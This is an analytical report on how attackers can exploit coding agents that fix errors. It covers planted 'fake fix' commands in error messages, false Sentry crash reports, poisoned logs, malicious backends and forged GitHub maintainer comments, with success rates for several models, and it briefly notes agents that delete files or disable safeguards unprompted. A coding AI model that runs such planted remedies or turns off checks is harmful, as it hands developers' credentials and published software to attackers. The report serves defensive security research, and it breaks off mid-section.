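# Supply-chain attacks on developers through coding agents: why trust in an agent's error fixes can be exploited

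## Coding agents, packages and what happens when an error is handed over

A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that can read files, run commands and install software to finish a programming task. Common examples are Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. Developers ask agents to write new code and to fix failures, such as a crashing program, a failing test or a build (the step that turns source code into a runnable program) that stops halfway. The agent looks for the cause, tries a fix and runs the program again, often while the developer does something else.

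The fix for an error is often a package written by a stranger. A software supply-chain attack reaches its victims through code, tools or services they depend on, and attackers used public package registries this way well before coding agents existed. Agents that fix errors may give attackers another way in. An attacker who writes the error message, the suggested fix or the package that seems to solve the problem may get code to run on the developer's machine, and from there reach the software the developer publishes.

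### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how a coding agent works, using OpenAI's Codex as the example. A program on the developer's machine places the developer's request in a longer text, the prompt, which also contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use and a note about the current folder. The model returns either a reply to the developer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies to the developer. A single request from the developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

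Engineers call the program around the model the harness. The model on its own can only produce text. The harness gives it input, runs the commands it proposes and determines which of them need the developer's approval first. Many harnesses also run commands in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. One product can therefore require approval for a command that another product with the same model runs automatically.

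Everything the model learns about a failure arrives as text in its growing prompt. Codex gives each message in the initial prompt a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. System messages rank highest, followed by the developer's configuration, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Command output enters as a separate kind of item, with an identifier that links it to the command that produced it. The identifier doesn't record provenance, meaning where the text came from and who had the power to write it. If the command displays a file, the output is whatever the file's author put there. If the command runs a program that fails, the output is diagnostic feedback (the text that a program, test, service or log returns about a failure), and the program's author chose most of the words.

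Agents can also receive text from outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A developer might use it to connect an agent to a database, a calendar or an error tracker such as Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from software already in use. A program called an MCP server gives the harness a list of tools, each with a name and a plain-language description, and the harness puts the list in the prompt. When the model requests one of these tools, the server runs it and returns text, which the harness adds to the prompt just as it adds command output. An error tracker returns crash reports, which may include text from the application's own users, such as what someone typed into a form just before it failed.

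MCP tools can also fall outside the harness's protections. Codex users usually add their own tools through MCP, but Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex. Tools from an MCP server have to enforce their own limits. A server can also change its list of tools during a conversation.

### Packages, registries and code that runs on installation

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of reusable code, by name from a public store called a registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can open an account on either and publish a package under a name that nobody has taken. A project lists the packages it needs in a dependency file (usually requirements.txt or pyproject.toml in Python, and package.json in JavaScript), so that someone new to the project can install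 them all with one command.

Packages depend on other packages, which the installer also fetches. Installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, according to an earlier measurement cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026), a study of how coding agents install software.

Installing a package can run code as well as copy files. Some packages need preparation on the machine where they will run, such as compiling a component for its processor, so registries have long let packages include install-time code, which runs before anyone uses the package. This code has the permissions of whoever started the installation. On a developer's machine, that commonly means access to source code, saved passwords and the keys for publishing new versions of the developer's own software. An agent usually works under the developer's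 account, so any package it installs gets the same access.

How easily this happens depends on the language. Python's standard installer, pip, runs a package's own build code when it downloads the package as source, but not when it downloads a prebuilt file, which most popular packages offer. For years npm ran the install scripts of every dependency by default. In June 2026 GitHub announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that npm v12 would skip those scripts unless the project explicitly allowed them. Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, dates its general release to July 8. The change is a real but partial improvement, because projects on older versions keep the old behaviour unless they change their settings, and a package's ordinary code still runs as soon as a program loads it. An agent that installs a package to fix an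 error will nearly always run the program next.

### Two names for one package

In Python, the name a programmer writes in the code to load a package, called the import name, can differ from the name under which the registry stores it, which complicates error fixing. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* gives the example of Pillow, a popular image-processing library. A programmer installs Pillow but loads it as PIL, because Pillow began as a modified copy of an older library called PIL and kept its import name so that existing programs would still work.

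A package's name on PyPI usually matches its import name by convention, but PyPI does not enforce any relation between the two. The Guide warns against installing a package just because its name appears in an import line, since it may be the wrong package or even a malicious one. Several packages on PyPI can also supply a module with the same import name.

People often confuse the name used to import a Python package with the name used to install it. The machine-learning library scikit-learn is imported as sklearn, and PyPI also holds a deprecated placeholder called sklearn, with instructions to install scikit-learn instead. Bagmar and Saraf counted about 1.77 million downloads of the placeholder over thirty days in mid-2026. Some of those downloads came from automated systems into which someone had written the wrong name, so the number of people who made the mistake must be smaller.

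Error messages add to the confusion because they use different kinds of name. When pip reports that it cannot find a package, the name it gives is a registry name, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What's the difference between a distribution package and an import package?* points out. Python's missing-module error gives the import name, so an agent that reads it has to work out a registry name from that.

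### Typosquatting, dependency confusion and indirect prompt injection

Typosquatting means registering a name that people easily mistake for a real package's name. One live example on PyPI is tdqm, which swaps two letters in the name of the progress-bar library tqdm. Bagmar and Saraf found the misspelling in more than 960 dependency files on GitHub, although their count included copies of the same project.

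Dependency confusion means getting an installer to take a package from an attacker's source instead of the intended one. For example, a company may keep an internal package on a private server. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, an installer that searches both places may choose the attacker's version. Checking the spelling doesn't help because the two names are identical.

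Indirect prompt injection targets the model instead of the installer. The attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else, such as a web page, a file or the output of a tool. The programmer Simon Willison describes this as smuggling malicious instructions to an agent. The attack can work because the model receives the developer's request and the attacker's text in the same prompt and may act on both.

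### A missing module, step by step

An ordinary repair without an attacker shows where an agent depends on other people. Suppose a developer downloads a small script that shrinks photographs, gets an error when running it and asks an agent to make it work.

1. The model asks to run the script, and the harness runs it. Python stops at the line that loads PIL and prints "No module named 'PIL'". The agent now relies on text from two sources: Python's developers wrote the fixed wording, and the author of the script supplied the name.

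2. The model chooses a package. The error contains only the import name, so the model has to infer that the registry name is Pillow. It may have learned this from its training data, or it may look in the project's instructions, in the dependency file or on the web. Other people wrote all of those. (Models also sometimes come up with package names that do not exist.)

3. The harness runs the installation, perhaps after asking the developer. The installer looks up Pillow on PyPI and downloads a version that Pillow's maintainers published. Pillow normally comes as a prebuilt file, so none of its code runs yet. With a different package, install-time code could run at this point. The agent relies on the registry to supply the right file and on the maintainers for what is in it.

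4. The harness runs the script again. Python loads Pillow, and the maintainers' code runs on the developer's machine. If a new error appears, its text goes into the prompt and the loop starts over.

5. The photographs shrink, and the model writes a short message: Pillow was missing, and the script now works. The developer may read nothing else.

The rerun in step 4 tests whether the script works, but it gives the agent almost no information about who wrote the package. Import names do not have to be unique, so a different package that supplied a module called PIL and behaved enough like Pillow would also have cleared the error.

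Many programs print more than Python did here. When an optional component is missing, a library's error message often includes the name of the package to install. This removes the guesswork in step 2, and an agent can copy the name from the message. The agent then relies on whoever wrote the message for both the diagnosis and the choice of fix.

### How often developers hand errors to agents

Most professional developers now appear to use coding agents, and a large share appear to use them every day, but estimates vary. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April, found much lower use, with 59% using agents at any frequency and 37% daily. Including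 other professionals does not explain the gap, since only 40% of the poll's full-stack developers used agents daily. Differences in who chose to respond probably matter more. JetBrains set regional quotas and reweighted its responses to resemble the world's developers, but it also sells coding agents.

Debugging is one of the main uses of AI in programming. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) covers more than 30,000 respondents. Of those who develop with AI, 61% said they use it for debugging, while 20% said they use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems already in service. The debugging figure includes people who paste an error into a chatbot and apply the fix themselves. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that the respondents are volunteers, recruited mainly through Stack Overflow's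 own website, blog and email list.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) classified about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Fixing something broken was the main purpose of 26% of the sessions, and that share fell from 33% to 19% over the period. The fall means that a smaller share of sessions started from a failure, but it is only weak evidence of how many failures agents encounter, because each session received a single label. A session that builds a new feature and runs into six errors on the way counts as building.

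In the same study, the agent took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Choosing a package while fixing an error is usually a decision of the second kind.

Developers have some control over whether the harness asks before it runs a command. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they block agents from making system changes without approval. Anthropic's usage records suggest looser control. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands,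 the typed instructions that run programs. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some of these commands.

The two sets of numbers are compatible because a developer who has permanently approved one family of commands can truthfully say that the agent is not on autopilot. Some of those approvals are very broad, though. About 43% of the command-line users had rules that allow a programming language's interpreter to run, which Anthropic considers close to allowing anything.

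Coding agents are also moving away from asking for approval by default. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action in place of the developer, blocks those it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest run. Anthropic justifies the change largely by arguing that people use approval prompts poorly.

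## The argument for why delegated error fixing can be exploited

The argument that attackers can exploit delegated error fixing has five premises:

1. Delegation: the developer hands the agent an error, along with the power to run commands.
2. Outside authorship: an outsider can write the error message, the suggested remedy or the package that seems to solve the problem.
3. Deference: the agent treats the remedy as guidance to act on.
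4. Execution: acting on the remedy runs code with the developer's permissions.
5. No check in time: nothing stops the code before it runs.

If all five conditions hold in the same repair, an outsider's code runs under the developer's account. For the attack to also reach the people who use the developer's software, the machine must have the means to publish that software.

### Why the conclusion needs all five

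Without delegation, a person reads the error and decides what to type. People follow bad advice too, but Bagmar and Saraf point out that a person usually pauses before pressing enter and may notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address. Agents remove that pause, which worked as a safeguard even though nobody designed it as one.

Without outside authorship, the agent could still make mistakes, but an attacker couldn't choose them. Without deference, the agent would treat the remedy as an untrusted suggestion and might look for the cause elsewhere. The attacker's code would never run without execution, or would run only in an isolated environment with nothing to steal. A timely check by the model, the harness, the registry or the developer would stop the attack before it did any harm.

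To catch an attack in time, an agent has to flag the package before installing it, because a package can run code while it installs. Sometimes an agent installs a package and only then warns the developer. Bagmar and Saraf record this separately as "install-then-flag" and do not count it as catching the attack.

The premises also have to hold for the same repair. A stranger's crash report may reach an agent that must ask permission before every command, while an agent that never asks may receive only errors from its own company's code. The share of repairs that an attacker could exploit is therefore no larger than the share for which the least common premise holds, and it could be much smaller. Even a small share may be enough for an attacker whose message reaches thousands of agents. A defender can stop the attack by making any one premise false.

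The premises about delegation and outside authorship describe ordinary practice, so few people would dispute them. A developer can be at risk without making a careless request. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a set of tests for agents that operate computers, includes tasks in which the user only asks the agent to open a project and follow its setup instructions, but the project's files contain the danger.

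The premises that the agent will defer to an error message and that no check will come in time are more doubtful, since both depend on the model and the harness. One reason to expect deference is that error messages mix facts about a failure with instructions for fixing it. *VATS* (2026), a study of attacks through error messages, warns that a model may confuse the two.

### The 0DIN demonstration

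In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, described an attack that combines all five premises. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) follows a developer who downloads an unfamiliar project from GitHub and asks Claude Code to get it running. The project's package does not work until someone initialises it, and it stops with an error message that includes the command for doing so. The command is a fake fix, a remedy that an attacker wrote and presented as the solution to an error. Claude Code runs the command, which starts a script in the project. The script fetches a short text from an internet record that the attacker controls and runs the text as a command. The attacker can then type commands on the developer's machine.

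The developer made one request, and Claude Code carried out every later step. Hall and Engelbrecht write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command, but they do not give the permission settings. The developer had either relaxed the approval prompts or approved commands that looked harmless.

The attacker wrote everything involved: the setup notes, the package, the error message, the script and the remote text. That makes this an easy case for the attacker, because the developer had already downloaded a stranger's project. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), which tested six coding assistants on planted repositories, identifies the download as the decisive moment, after which the assistants trusted the attacker's files as they would legitimate project code. An attacker who could only add text to a crash report would control much less of the material.

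The evidence that agents defer to error messages is limited. Claude Code ran the command in the error message, but it had already read the same command in the project's setup notes, which described it as a required first step. The demonstration therefore cannot show how much the error message added. The advice was also accurate in the narrow sense that the package would not work until someone ran the command. By contrast, every agent configuration that Bagmar and Saraf tested refused to install a package that an error message had suggested.

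The argument is clearest about execution. The attacker's session ran under the developer's user account, could read every secret in the environment, and could set up a way to regain access.

Neither the agent nor the developer caught the attack in time. The agent did not check what the script would fetch, and the developer saw only two bland lines of output, the second reporting that the environment was ready. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* notes that a company with very tightly controlled network access could have caught the attack, but that most developers do not work in such a setting.

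Hall and Engelbrecht report one successful demonstration against one agent, but don't give the number of attempts or a success rate. One success shows that the attack can work, but it does not support the statement in Tom's Hardware that almost every agent is susceptible.

### Whether the repository was harmless

The repository contained a readable script that fetched text from an outside record and ran it. A reviewer could not have known what the text would be, because the final command was stored elsewhere and the attacker could replace it at any time without changing a file in the repository. But a reviewer could have seen that whoever controlled the record would control the machine. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore overstate their case when they say that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner or human reviewer would have caught the attack.

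Monperrus (2026), in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, calls fetching a script from the internet and running it without reading it a classic bad practice that was already risky when people did it by hand.

In 0DIN's defence, some legitimate installers work the same way, so a scanner that flagged every such script would raise many false alarms. A busy reviewer might well let the script pass. Still, the repository did contain something to find, and the agent could have opened the script and stopped. This matters for the premise that no check comes in time.

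The instruction to run the setup command was visible in both the notes and the error message, and only the command's effect was hidden. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* is therefore imprecise when it describes the attack as hiding prompts in a repository.

Attackers have used a similar structure in a real package. Endor Labs' *A new npm package for Web3 and MEV developers* describes an npm package aimed at cryptocurrency developers. Its published files looked clean, but it fetched harmful code from GitHub during installation.

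### What a developer's machine gives an attacker

The harm from the attack depends mostly on the execution premise, because a developer's permissions usually give access to credentials for other systems. Many of these credentials are tokens, which are strings of characters that a program uses instead of a password.

Malware aimed at developers is a good guide to what attackers value. In August 2026 a worm (malware that spreads itself) called ChainDrop infected packages on npm. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that it searched each machine for:

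- keys to cloud services
- tokens for GitHub and npm, and credentials for PyPI and the Ruby registry
- SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other computers
- cryptocurrency wallets
- histories of the commands the developer had typed
- settings and login data of AI coding tools.

GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, counted 469 file locations that the worm checked across Linux, Windows and macOS. An earlier version checked 189. Many of the new locations belong to AI agents, including Codex and Cursor.

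Estimates of how many secrets a typical machine holds vary widely. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers' machines. Do you?* reports an average of 150 per machine in a GitGuardian sample of developers' machines, but cautions against applying the figure to developers in general. Some of those secrets were in the history files of coding agents. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) covers roughly 6,900 machines compromised by an earlier worm, Shai-Hulud 2. Most of these held ten or fewer secrets, while 44% held more than ten and 5% held more than a hundred.

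The samples are not directly comparable. In the larger one, 59% of the machines were build servers, which compile and test code automatically. A few machines with very many secrets can also raise an average. Even the lower figures are serious for a victim, since one credential can be enough to do harm.

A stolen credential often leads to others. A token from a developer's machine may give access to private source code, the code may contain keys to a cloud service, and those keys may give access to the systems a company runs for its customers. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) explains that attackers don't need to know in advance which credential matters, because they can collect everything and sort it later.

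### How one theft reaches other people

A token for publishing packages is especially valuable because an attacker who steals it can release new versions under the developer's name, and people who already trust the package will install them. Developers who publish on npm may keep such a token on their own machine or in a build system, as Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack* explains.

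ChainDrop did this automatically. Once it had an npm token, it listed every package the account could publish, added install-time code to each one, raised the version number and published the result. The packages kept working as before. When another developer installed an infected version and the install-time code ran, the worm searched that machine for tokens too.

The first Shai-Hulud worm had spread in much the same way in September 2025. It compromised more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. "Once the first person got compromised, there was no stopping it," a researcher at the security company Aikido told KrebsOnSecurity (2025). In another outbreak, Unit 42 traced 32 infected packages to one compromised account and one automated build pipeline.

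The August 2026 outbreak began with a single release of keyv, a storage library downloaded more than 600 million times in the previous month, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026). GitGuardian dates the last known malicious release to just under fifteen hours later. By then the worm had compromised over 1,300 package versions, and the affected packages had a combined 2 billion monthly downloads, according to CSA Singapore's government advisory *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026).

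Those download figures are a poor measure of how many people the worm harmed, because they cover a whole month, while the worm was publishing for less than a day, and automated systems download the same packages repeatedly. Unit 42 detected the worm running in ten separate environments, a count limited to what one security company can observe. The worms did not need a coding agent to spread, so they are not evidence of how often agents run fake fixes, though they are strong evidence of what an attacker can do with a stolen publishing token.

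The execution premise has limits, because npm v12 skips install scripts by default. ChainDrop relied on such a script, yet it still spread four weeks after v12's release. The new default would not have stopped the 0DIN attack, because the agent ran the setup command itself.

The agent's environment matters more. If the agent runs in a sandbox with no credentials and little network access, the attacker's code may run but reach almost nothing. This setup does not meet the premise that the agent has the developer's permissions.

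### Neighbouring problems

Coding agents can cause harm in other ways that look similar. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the harm would still have occurred if no attacker had planted or altered the error messages, advice or packages involved in the repair.

A coding agent can create a security risk without being deceived, by writing insecure code. GitGuardian's report on secrets found that code changes co-written with Claude Code exposed passwords and keys at about twice the rate for public GitHub as a whole. An attacker may later find and use those secrets.

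An agent that misbehaves unprompted also fails this test. It might delete files it was told to keep, or turn off a safeguard to finish faster. The resulting command could be identical to one an attacker planted, so an investigator has to find out whether it came from the model or from something the model read.

The argument does not apply when a person chose the malicious package, because the attack then does not depend on the agent's judgement. The package that Endor Labs found was presented as a decoder for error messages. A developer who chooses it and installs it by hand suffers an ordinary software supply-chain attack. The same is true if the developer tells an agent to install it by name, since the agent is carrying out the developer's choice. But if an agent finds the package on its own while trying to understand an error, and installs it without checking it, all five premises hold.

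### Two borderline cases

Sometimes the error is genuine and the agent chooses the official fix, but an attacker has tampered with that fix. Attackers put malicious code into two official releases of LiteLLM, a popular library for building AI applications. The code stole credentials from developers who installed or updated the package. PyPI removed the releases within hours of detection, according to The Hacker News (2026). If an agent had met an error caused by a missing LiteLLM package while the malicious releases were available, it could have installed the correct package and still run the attackers' code.

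This case fits the argument, since outside authorship requires an outsider to write only one of the error, the remedy or the package. But the agent was hardly to blame for deferring to the remedy. It had good reason to trust it, and a careful developer would probably have done the same. Training agents to distrust error messages would not have helped.

Checking a package's origin might not help either. Unit 42 found code in ChainDrop for publishing through one project's own build process, so that the infected package would carry a valid signed record of its origin. The researchers did not see this code run.

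The other borderline case is a hypothetical version of the 0DIN demonstration in which the harness shows the developer the setup command and the developer approves it. The prompt would show only a short command containing the project's name, and nothing about what the script would fetch. An approval can stop an attack only if the person sees something that might lead them to refuse. The fifth premise should therefore mean that no effective check came in time, so this case still counts even though a person checked the command before it ran.

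Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including anything its scripts fetch. If a developer saw all of that and approved it, the attack would be closer to one in which a person chose a malicious package.

### Why errors suit attackers

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes how attackers can plant instructions in many of the files an agent reads. Errors are an especially convenient place for these instructions because the developer has already asked for a fix, so the attacker's command can pass for the next step of the task. An agent summarising a web page, by contrast, has no reason to install software, and an attacker has to divert it from its task.

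Agents also normally run commands during a repair, so one more installation or setup step does not stand out. A rule against all such steps would stop agents from fixing many real errors.

An attacker who controls a package can decide when it fails. The 0DIN package was designed to stop when the agent needed it to work, and its error message included the remedy. The attacker still has to get the package or the message to an agent, which may mean deceiving a person first. Hall and Engelbrecht suggest that an attacker could share a link in a job posting, a tutorial or a chat message.

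Afterwards, a successful attack can look like a successful repair. ChainDrop let installations finish without errors or warnings, and the infected packages did what their users expected. Developers have little reason to recheck a fix that worked.

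## Whether agents act on error messages written by an attacker

To get an agent to run a fake fix, an attacker has to put a message in front of it, and the agent has to treat the message as advice. There is good evidence that outsiders can write such messages, but it is less clear whether agents follow them. In tests from 2026, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and two studies got opposite results from the same model in the same product.

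### False crash reports in Sentry

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) introduced "Agentjacking", an attack on agents that read crash reports from Sentry. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, code on the page sends a report to the site owner's Sentry account. The code uses a key called a DSN, which any visitor can find in the page's source. Sentry describes this as safe in its documentation because a DSN only lets people submit reports, not read them.

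Someone who copies the DSN can also report a crash that never happened, and Sentry accepts whatever text the report contains. Tenet's false reports included a "Resolution" that looked like Sentry's own guidance. From there the attack needs only an ordinary request:

1. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors in Sentry.
2. The agent fetches the reports, including the false one, through Sentry's MCP server.
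3. The model takes the "Resolution" for Sentry's advice and requests the command in it.
4. The command runs an npm package that the attacker controls, which can send the developer's credentials to the attacker.

The attacker supplies only a crash report and a package, and doesn't break into anything or contact the developer. The project is the developer's own, unlike in the 0DIN demonstration.

A developer who reads only an error report can't tell whether it came from a real crash, while an agent that has the application's code open can check whether the reported crash fits the code. Tenet therefore overstates the difference when it argues that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot verify whether a report came from a real crash. The check is useful only if the agent makes it before running the command.

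According to HackRead's *Agentjacking*, Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3, six days before publishing. Sentry added a content filter. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that Sentry also says it cannot technically fix the root cause. That position is understandable because Sentry has to accept reports from browsers it doesn't control, and a well-made false report looks like a real one. A filter can block text that resembles known attacks, but an attacker can write text that doesn't. Companies that use Sentry should assume that outsiders can still send it false reports.

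### What Tenet's figures measure

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with a DSN that would accept false reports. Forkast adds that 71 of them were in the top million of Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity. This is strong evidence that outsiders can write error reports, but the count is a poor measure of how many organisations an attacker could compromise, because an organisation with an exposed DSN is safe from this particular attack if none of its developers connect an agent to Sentry.

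More than 100 agents acted on the planted errors. Some belonged to independent developers and others to large companies, including one worth roughly $250 billion, according to TechSpective (2026). These are the most valuable results in Tenet's research because the agents ran in real organisations, presumably with the settings their developers had chosen. But Tenet's summary gives only the successes. An agent that read a false report and ignored it would probably have sent nothing back, so a success rate can't be calculated from the count.

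Tenet measured a success rate of 85%. Forkast attributes this to controlled tests of Claude Code and treats the 100 agents as a separate exercise, though press accounts differ on whether the figure also covers Cursor and Codex. The rate describes how often Tenet's own reports worked in its own tests, not the share of exposed organisations that an attacker could compromise.

Tenet also has a commercial interest in the result. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026) notes that the company raised $6 million to launch technology that predicts and blocks harmful actions by agents. Tenet concludes in its post that the attack can now be caught only while the agent is running, which is when its product works. This interest doesn't make the demonstration false, and Sentry accepts in its reply that the problem is real, but it is a good reason to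 look to other researchers for how often agents defer.

### Other messages that outsiders can write

Besides error trackers, attackers can also plant text in application logs and bug reports. An application's logs often include the input that caused a failure, so anyone who can use the application can add text to them by entering something that makes it fail. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that this requires no access to the company's cloud account. On GitHub, anyone with an account can usually comment on a public project's bug reports, where agents look for fixes.

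Other attacks require more access, because an attacker who wants to control the responses of a company's internal service has to compromise the service or work for the team that runs it. Outsiders can therefore easily write text that appears in crash reports, logs and public comments, but have more difficulty writing the error messages that come from private systems.

### Planted remedies in cloud logs

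In April 2026 Shah tested whether eight models would follow fixes suggested in logs. Shah stored 32 attacks and 10 harmless records in a real Amazon cloud account. Each attack described a plausible failure and included a command presented as the fix, which might give an account wider permissions or download and run a program. The models could read the logs and request commands, but the test program intercepted every command instead of running it. Each model faced each attack five times, or 160 trials per model.

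The table gives the results when the prompt told the model it could investigate and fix problems. The first column of figures counts only trials in which the first dangerous command the model requested exactly matched the planted one.

| Model | Requested the planted command | Flagged the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 9% |
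| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 72% |

Shah concludes that recognising an attack and resisting it are different abilities. Results for GPT-4o and Devstral support this, since both flagged about the same share of attacks but GPT-4o requested the planted command more than three times as often. In a more direct example, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one remedy as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, but still requested the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system.

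The Claude results are weaker support, although Shah relies on them too. Sonnet 4.6 flagged 72% of the attacks and requested a dangerous command, though never the planted one, in 19% of trials. Those shares add up to less than 100%, so all the dangerous commands may have come from trials in which Sonnet missed the attack. The same is true of Opus 4.6, which requested dangerous commands in 16% of the attack trials. It also did so in 18% of the trials with harmless logs, so the attacks did not make it request them more often overall.

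Llama requested dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless logs. Some of these logs described past incidents that someone had already fixed. A model that repeats old repairs it finds in a log can do damage without any attacker.

Adding an instruction not to carry out any fixes cut the rate below 2% for every model except Llama, which still requested the planted command in 30% of trials. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents in Tenet's research ran the attacker's code even when told to ignore it. Shah's instruction was different because it ruled out all fixes, so a developer who wants an error fixed cannot use it.

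Shah's rates also may not apply to commercial coding agents, because they come from a purpose-built harness. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were old models by 2026, so the highest rates are weak evidence about the agents most developers now use.

### The same text in a document, a log and a live failure

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied errors returned by a running service. Their experiments used a small to-do application divided between two imaginary teams. The attacker controlled the backend. The agent worked for the other team and had to find out why a test against the backend was failing.

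A backend can legitimately report its own failures, but it has no authority over another team's files or passwords. The attack uses error messages to request actions beyond that authority. When the agent triggered a particular failure, the backend returned an error that gave a plausible cause and presented the attacker's chosen action as the way to recover. The ten actions tested included installing a package, sending out an API key (a secret code that gives access to a service), deleting the agent's history and repeating a test a hundred times.

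Each action was tested 15 times with each of five models in each of four programming languages, and the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of the 3,000 trials (94.8%). A trial counted as a success only if the agent completed the action, so printing or describing a command was not enough. Even the most resistant model, GPT-5.4-mini, completed the action in 86.3% of its trials. The most relevant action for a software supply-chain attack is installing the attacker's package, which every model did in every trial of that action.

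A separate experiment by Fu and colleagues comes closer than those totals to showing why the agents complied. They wrote one message for each of three of the actions (collecting account details, sending out an API key and changing file permissions) and delivered identical text in three ways: in a debugging document, in a log linked to the failure, or in the backend's live response to the agent's request. Each percentage below comes from 45 trials.

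| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Live failure response | 93.3% | 97.8% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded once in 45 trials when the text was in a document and 44 times when it was in a live response. The wording was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Agents overlooking the document can't explain it either, because the developer asked them to inspect it.

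This is the best evidence that agents defer to errors in particular, rather than to text in general, but the cause is partly unclear. A live service can repeat its message whenever the agent tries again, so the agents may have read it more often in that condition. The failing test may also have made them more likely to try something. Both effects would also help a real attacker, but a defender would want to know which matters more.

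A running service has further advantages over a planted file. In another experiment, the backend chose each message based on what the agent had already done, and led it to collect network information in two rounds and then steal a credential. All three models tested completed the sequence in all 15 trials. One malicious backend serving ten agents that belonged to different developers compromised an average of 8.5 to 9.9 of them, depending on the model.

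The researchers also got an agent to copy the malicious message into a new test file, which then misled a new agent that had never contacted the backend. The chain continued for all five steps they tried, so when many developers work on the same software, removing the compromised service might not end the attack.

### Results on Codex and Claude Code

Attacks succeeded less often in commercial products than in the simple research harness that Fu and colleagues used for most of their trials. The success rate fell from 84.7% to 61.3% when GPT-5.4-mini ran in Codex, and from 98.0% to 58.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in Claude Code.

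The averages combine very different results for different actions. Neither product changed the file permissions or added the attacker's login key, as the original messages instructed. But Codex installed the attacker's package in 14 of 15 trials and Claude Code in all 15. The products seem to have rejected requests that looked dangerous and followed those that looked like normal development work, such as installing a package.

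Some of the resistance also depended on phrasing, because several blocked attacks regained part of their success after the researchers reworded them.

Fu and colleagues ran all of these tests in a small application, with secrets and packages they had made for the purpose and no person approving commands. They expect the attack to work elsewhere but do not claim that the same rates would hold in real projects. The lack of approval matters especially for the commercial products, since many developers still use settings under which the harness requires approval before running an unfamiliar command.

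### Forging the author of a fix

An agent could protect itself by checking who wrote a suggested fix. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents already do this to some extent. When a developer asked them to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had suggested in a GitHub discussion, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI generally refused to run a command from a commenter who was not a maintainer.

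The researchers then forged comments that appeared to come from a maintainer. GitHub returns each comment as a record that contains the author's name and role, which GitHub fills in, and the text, which the commenter writes. An attacker can write text that imitates a second record with a maintainer's name. Ordinary software would still read this as one comment by the attacker, but a language model may read it as two and attribute the attacker's command to the maintainer.

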